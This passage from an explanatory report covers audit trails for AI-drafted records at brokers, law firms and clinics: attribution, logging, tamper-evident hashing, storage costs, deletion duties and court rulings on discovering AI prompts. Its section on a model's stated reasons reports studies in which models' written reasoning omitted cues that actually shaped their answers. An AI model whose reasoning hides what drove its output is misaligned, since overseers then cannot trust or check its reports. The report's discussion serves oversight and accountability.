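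The SEC published this explanation on 3 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It still applies to the simplest case, in which a model changes a stored record by itself. The trail must then include the change and its time, but there may be no individual to identify.

Attribution is less clear when a person and a model share the work. If a broker highlights a paragraph in a stored client note and clicks "rewrite", she has modified the record much as if she had used a spelling checker, and the trail should identify her. If she tells an agent to "tidy up my client notes" and it changes 300 of them overnight, she started the process but didn't choose any particular change.

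AI agents often work through their users' accounts, which can make the audit trail misleading. If an agent changes 300 of a broker's notes at three in the morning, the system may record the changes as hers, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that she made them. She could also alter a note herself and blame the agent.

A sensible firm would log the person whose authority the agent used, the agent and its model version, and whoever accepted the change, if anyone did. The rule doesn't expressly require all of this, but it does require any other information needed to ensure that the record is authentic and reliable, and a trail that attributes a model's changes to a person is hardly reliable.

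### Keeping a log and reproducing an output

Running the same prompt again may return different text, so a firm that needs to know exactly what a model wrote has to log the output when the model produces it.

Vendors also retire old models, often within a couple of years of release, and then only customers who run the model on their own computers can still use it. Firms must keep client emails for years, so an email will often outlast the model that drafted it. Some product names refer to whichever version is newest, so a log that contains only such a name may not identify the model, even if the vendor still offers that model.

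SEC Rule 17a-4(e)(8) requires a broker to be able to produce its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months. If the broker has changed its computer system and can't reproduce a report in any format, it must produce the parameters it used to generate the report. The parameters are a reasonable substitute for a report from an ordinary program, because the data and parameters determine the result. A prompt and settings don't determine an AI model's text in the same way, so they can't replace the output.

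An investigator can still rerun a prompt to find out what it tends to produce. Suppose the investigator runs the prompt about Mrs Ortiz 100 times with the instruction not to dwell on the fee and 100 times without it. If 62 emails omit the fee in the first group and 4 in the second, the instruction almost certainly makes the omission more likely. The test doesn't prove that the instruction caused the omission in her email. It also has to use the model version that drafted her email, because a later version may respond differently.

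### A model's stated reasons

A model's explanation of why it left the fee out of an email is unreliable. In a new session, the model has no record of how it produced the email, so it generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text.

The explanations a model writes while drafting are also weak evidence of why it wrote what it did. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic's researchers, when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, but nobody can confirm that by reading their reasoning alone.

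A firm may want to keep a model's reasoning if the vendor supplies it, partly because it can contain an alarming sentence that someone should have noticed. The absence of such a sentence proves little. For example, a broker's instruction about a fee may have determined the text even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Gaps in the logs that firms have

Commercial tools don't always log everything their customers expect. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft's Copilot could summarize a file without the usual audit log entry if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault but didn't notify customers, so a firm that relied on the log may not know that earlier entries are missing.

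Programs that call a model directly, without a chat window, may keep no history unless the developer adds one. In a federal case in Connecticut, for example, an environmental group suing over a Shell fuel terminal hired a historian as an expert witness. Her assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud to pick out relevant documents. The group told Shell that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, according to *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a case note from Minerva26, which sells research tools to litigators.

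Some firms choose "zero data retention", under which the vendor doesn't store prompts and outputs, with exceptions that vary by vendor. This protects client information from a breach at the vendor, but it leaves no record unless the firm keeps its own. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that on 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks.

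Under Blanche's memo, prosecutors assessing a company's compliance program should ask whether its records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and decided and what the AI system did. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems. The Department of Justice (2026) plans to apply the guidance to companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It creates no new legal duty, and the department doesn't want to be a "general regulator" of AI, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026). But a drug company may have to take it seriously, because misleading drug promotion can be a crime.

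If a broker keeps required records in a vendor's chat history, Rule 17a-4 generally requires the vendor to file a written undertaking with the SEC that the records belong to the broker and that the vendor won't obstruct regulators. A vendor's standard terms for a chat product are unlikely to include this undertaking, and the broker remains responsible for the records in any case.

#### Personal accounts

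The largest gap in an audit trail is probably staff use of personal AI accounts. In 2024 Cyberhaven, a data-protection software company, reported that about three quarters of the ChatGPT accounts in use at the workplaces it monitored were not corporate accounts. That figure is old, Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in the problem, and many employers have since bought their own AI tools. But an employer's logs still miss prompts that a broker types into a personal phone.

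These prompts may still exist where the firm can't find them. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, imagines a manager who pastes internal emails and a draft legal assessment into a consumer tool on a personal device, then forwards the polished result to the legal department. When a lawsuit follows, the other side demands all related AI material, "including prompts, outputs, settings, and logs", and the company has to search for a conversation it didn't know about in an account it doesn't control.

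### Proving that nobody altered the log

A log is only useful as evidence if others believe that the firm hasn't changed it. One common method is hashing. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. To protect a whole log, the system includes the previous fingerprint in each new one:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, followed by entry *n*)

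If someone later deletes the broker's instruction from entry 40, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a party outside its control, such as a time-stamping service.

A signed provenance record adds the identity of whoever created or changed a file. The software attaches a statement such as "model X produced this draft and an employee edited it" and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the statement. The best-known standard, C2PA, suits images, videos and documents better than ordinary emails, because copying plain text into another program usually does not copy the signed record.

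Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the log was complete or true to begin with. A hash can show that entry 40 hasn't changed since Tuesday, but not that the broker made no other drafts on Monday. A signature shows which key signed a statement, so if the drafting software wrongly records that a person reviewed the email, the signature on that record will still be valid.

### What storage costs

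Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff who each exchange 50 messages a day with a model on 250 working days a year. That makes 12.5 million exchanges. A prompt and its output might take 8 kilobytes together, which is a few pages of plain text:

12,500,000 × 8 KB = 100 GB a year

If the firm also keeps 200 kilobytes of retrieved documents for each exchange, it needs another 2.5 terabytes. Three years of records, plus a backup copy, take up about 15.6 terabytes. Storing them costs about $3,700 a year at two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage. The lowest storage bill in SIFMA's survey of broker-dealers was $80,000, so firms presumably pay mostly for software, indexing and support.

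The firm can reduce the total further by storing each document only once. If the 12.5 million exchanges drew on 50,000 different documents, those documents would take up 10 gigabytes, and each log entry would need only their fingerprints instead of full copies. This also preserves the old fee table when someone replaces it. Agents would increase these figures, because an agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one task.

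Reading the logs would cost far more than storing them. At one minute each, 12.5 million exchanges would take about 208,000 hours to read, or a year of full-time work for roughly 100 people. A random sample of one in a thousand would take about 208 hours. The strongest objection to a full trail therefore concerns what the stored text contains and who can demand it, rather than the cost of storage.

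### Confidential information and duties to delete

Prompts often contain more sensitive information than the final text. A doctor who asks for a two-sentence reply about blood pressure tablets may paste in five years of notes, and a lawyer may include a client's admission that would never appear in a letter. A log collects this information in one place, often where more people can see it than could open the original file. Logging document identifiers instead of the pasted text reduces the risk, provided the originals stay in the patient's chart or the client's file under the usual access controls.

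An audit trail also has to record what a model could read, not just what someone uploaded. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a ruling of 2 December 2026 against a man representing himself in a trademark case with Airbnb. He had given OpenAI's agent Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but the magistrate judge held that access counted as submission under the court's protective order. A law firm that logs only uploads could miss such a breach.

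European data protection law generally requires organizations to delete personal data they no longer need, and gives people a right to request deletion. A firm can refuse if a law obliges it to keep the data. So if a regulator clearly required investment firms to keep prompts, they would have good grounds to refuse a client's request to delete her data, whereas a suggestion that they consider keeping logs gives them much weaker grounds.

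A firm could delete the text of a prompt and keep its fingerprint. If the broker later produced a copy, the firm could use the fingerprint to check whether it was genuine. Nobody could reconstruct the prompt from the fingerprint, so an investigator without a copy would learn only that a prompt had existed.

US government agencies have clearer instructions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers how agencies should decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records, and confirms that they can dispose of those records only under an approved schedule. It doesn't apply to private firms. As a federal agency, the SEC has to decide which of its own staff's AI materials are records, but it hasn't yet settled which of brokers' AI materials are.

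### Logs in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, and a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting them. Two protections against disclosure matter most for AI logs. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of litigation, especially a lawyer's thinking.

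Courts have protected lawyers' own prompts the most. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), federal courts in California treated prompts that lawyers had written for a case as work product. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) describes this protection as nearly absolute.

The best-known ruling against protection is Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense, without his lawyers' direction. After the FBI seized about 31 of these documents, Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them, for several reasons:

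- Claude isn't a lawyer, so the chats were not communications between a client and his lawyer.
- They weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it use chats for training and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
- Heppner wasn't using Claude to obtain legal advice, which Claude disclaims giving. Rakoff called this perhaps a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but sending them the results later didn't make the chats privileged.
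- They weren't work product, because his lawyers hadn't asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, which might then have resembled an expert who assists a lawyer. He also didn't decide whether a paid business account with strict confidentiality terms would change the result.

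Other courts have protected people's own AI chats. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal court in Michigan refused to order a self-represented woman to hand over her AI material. The court reasoned that work product loses its protection through disclosure to an opponent, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons". In June 2026 a New York court reached a similar result for another self-represented litigant in *Assini v. Hayward*, and the Texas Business Court protected a businessman's ChatGPT conversations in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026).

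Arnold & Porter argues that *Heppner* and *Warner* are consistent because Warner was in effect her own lawyer. *Tate Group* is harder to reconcile with *Heppner*, because the businessman had lawyers and still received protection for his own chats. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) calls *Tate Group* an express rejection of *Heppner*, while Spencer Fane reports that the Texas court found *Heppner* beside the point because Texas has its own, broader rule. If Spencer Fane is right, the decision will carry less weight in federal courts. The Texas court did order disclosure of the documents the businessman had given to ChatGPT.

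#### What this means for regulated professionals

None of these protections is likely to help the broker who wrote the prompt about Mrs Ortiz, because the broker wrote it in the ordinary course of business, with no lawsuit expected and no lawyer involved. If the firm kept the prompt, FINRA can probably obtain it, and so can Mrs Ortiz's lawyers in arbitration. The protections probably don't cover the prompts behind the law firm's web page either, because those concern marketing rather than advice to a client. A patient who sues a doctor can also expect to see the doctor's relevant prompts, since medical privilege protects the patient, not the doctor.

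Expert witnesses have even less protection. In November 2026 a federal judge upheld an order requiring the environmental group in the fuel terminal case to disclose the prompts its expert's team used. He held that prompts used to choose which documents the expert would review are part of the basis for her opinions. A securities expert who uses a model to sort 10,000 fund emails for a trial should therefore keep every prompt.

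Courts can also order the disclosure of chats by people who aren't involved in a lawsuit. On 5 January 2026, a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs in a copyright case brought by news organizations and others, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Rakoff cited that ruling when he found that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality.

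Courts can limit demands for data on AI use. In a copyright case against the image generator Midjourney, a California magistrate judge ordered three film studios to produce some data on their AI use but rejected broader requests as irrelevant or protected, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

The risk of disclosure gives a firm a reason to log less, but a log can also help it. If a principal rejected a draft because it omitted the fee and someone sent it anyway, the log would be the principal's best defense.

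### Minimal, moderate and full trails

| Level | What the firm keeps | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Final text, recipients, times of sending, and any approval | What each client received, and who approved it | Whether a model wrote it, what the broker asked for, or whether the reviewer changed anything |
| Moderate | Also the prompt, the output behind the final text, the model version, and identifiers of retrieved documents | What the broker asked for, and whether an error was already in the output or came from a later edit | What a retrieved document contained if someone has since replaced it, or what was in drafts the broker discarded |
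| Full | Also copies of retrieved documents, settings, every draft, each reviewer's actions, an agent's steps, and a chain of hashes | Whether the draft contradicted its sources, and whether anyone has altered the log since | Why the model chose its words, whether the reviewer paid attention, or what staff did outside the system |

A minimal trail meets most of the undisputed requirements and may be enough for routine service messages. But in a dispute like the one over Mrs Ortiz's email, the firm could not tell from it whether the broker was careless or dishonest.

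The moderate trail adds the evidence most likely to settle who was at fault, and it costs little to store. For the law firm's web page, it would show whether someone put the false success rate in the prompt or the model added it. It also contains client information that an opponent might obtain, so a firm should set a deletion date for any part that no rule requires it to keep.

A full trail makes most sense where an error could be serious and the sources change often, as with messages about fund performance or drug risks, or messages that agents send without review. Clinics have good reason to be selective because, although a doctor's replies to patients are high-risk, a log of every draft and retrieved chart would duplicate much of the medical record. Keeping the signed reply, the model's draft and links to the chart entries the model used would capture most of the useful evidence with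 far fewer copies.
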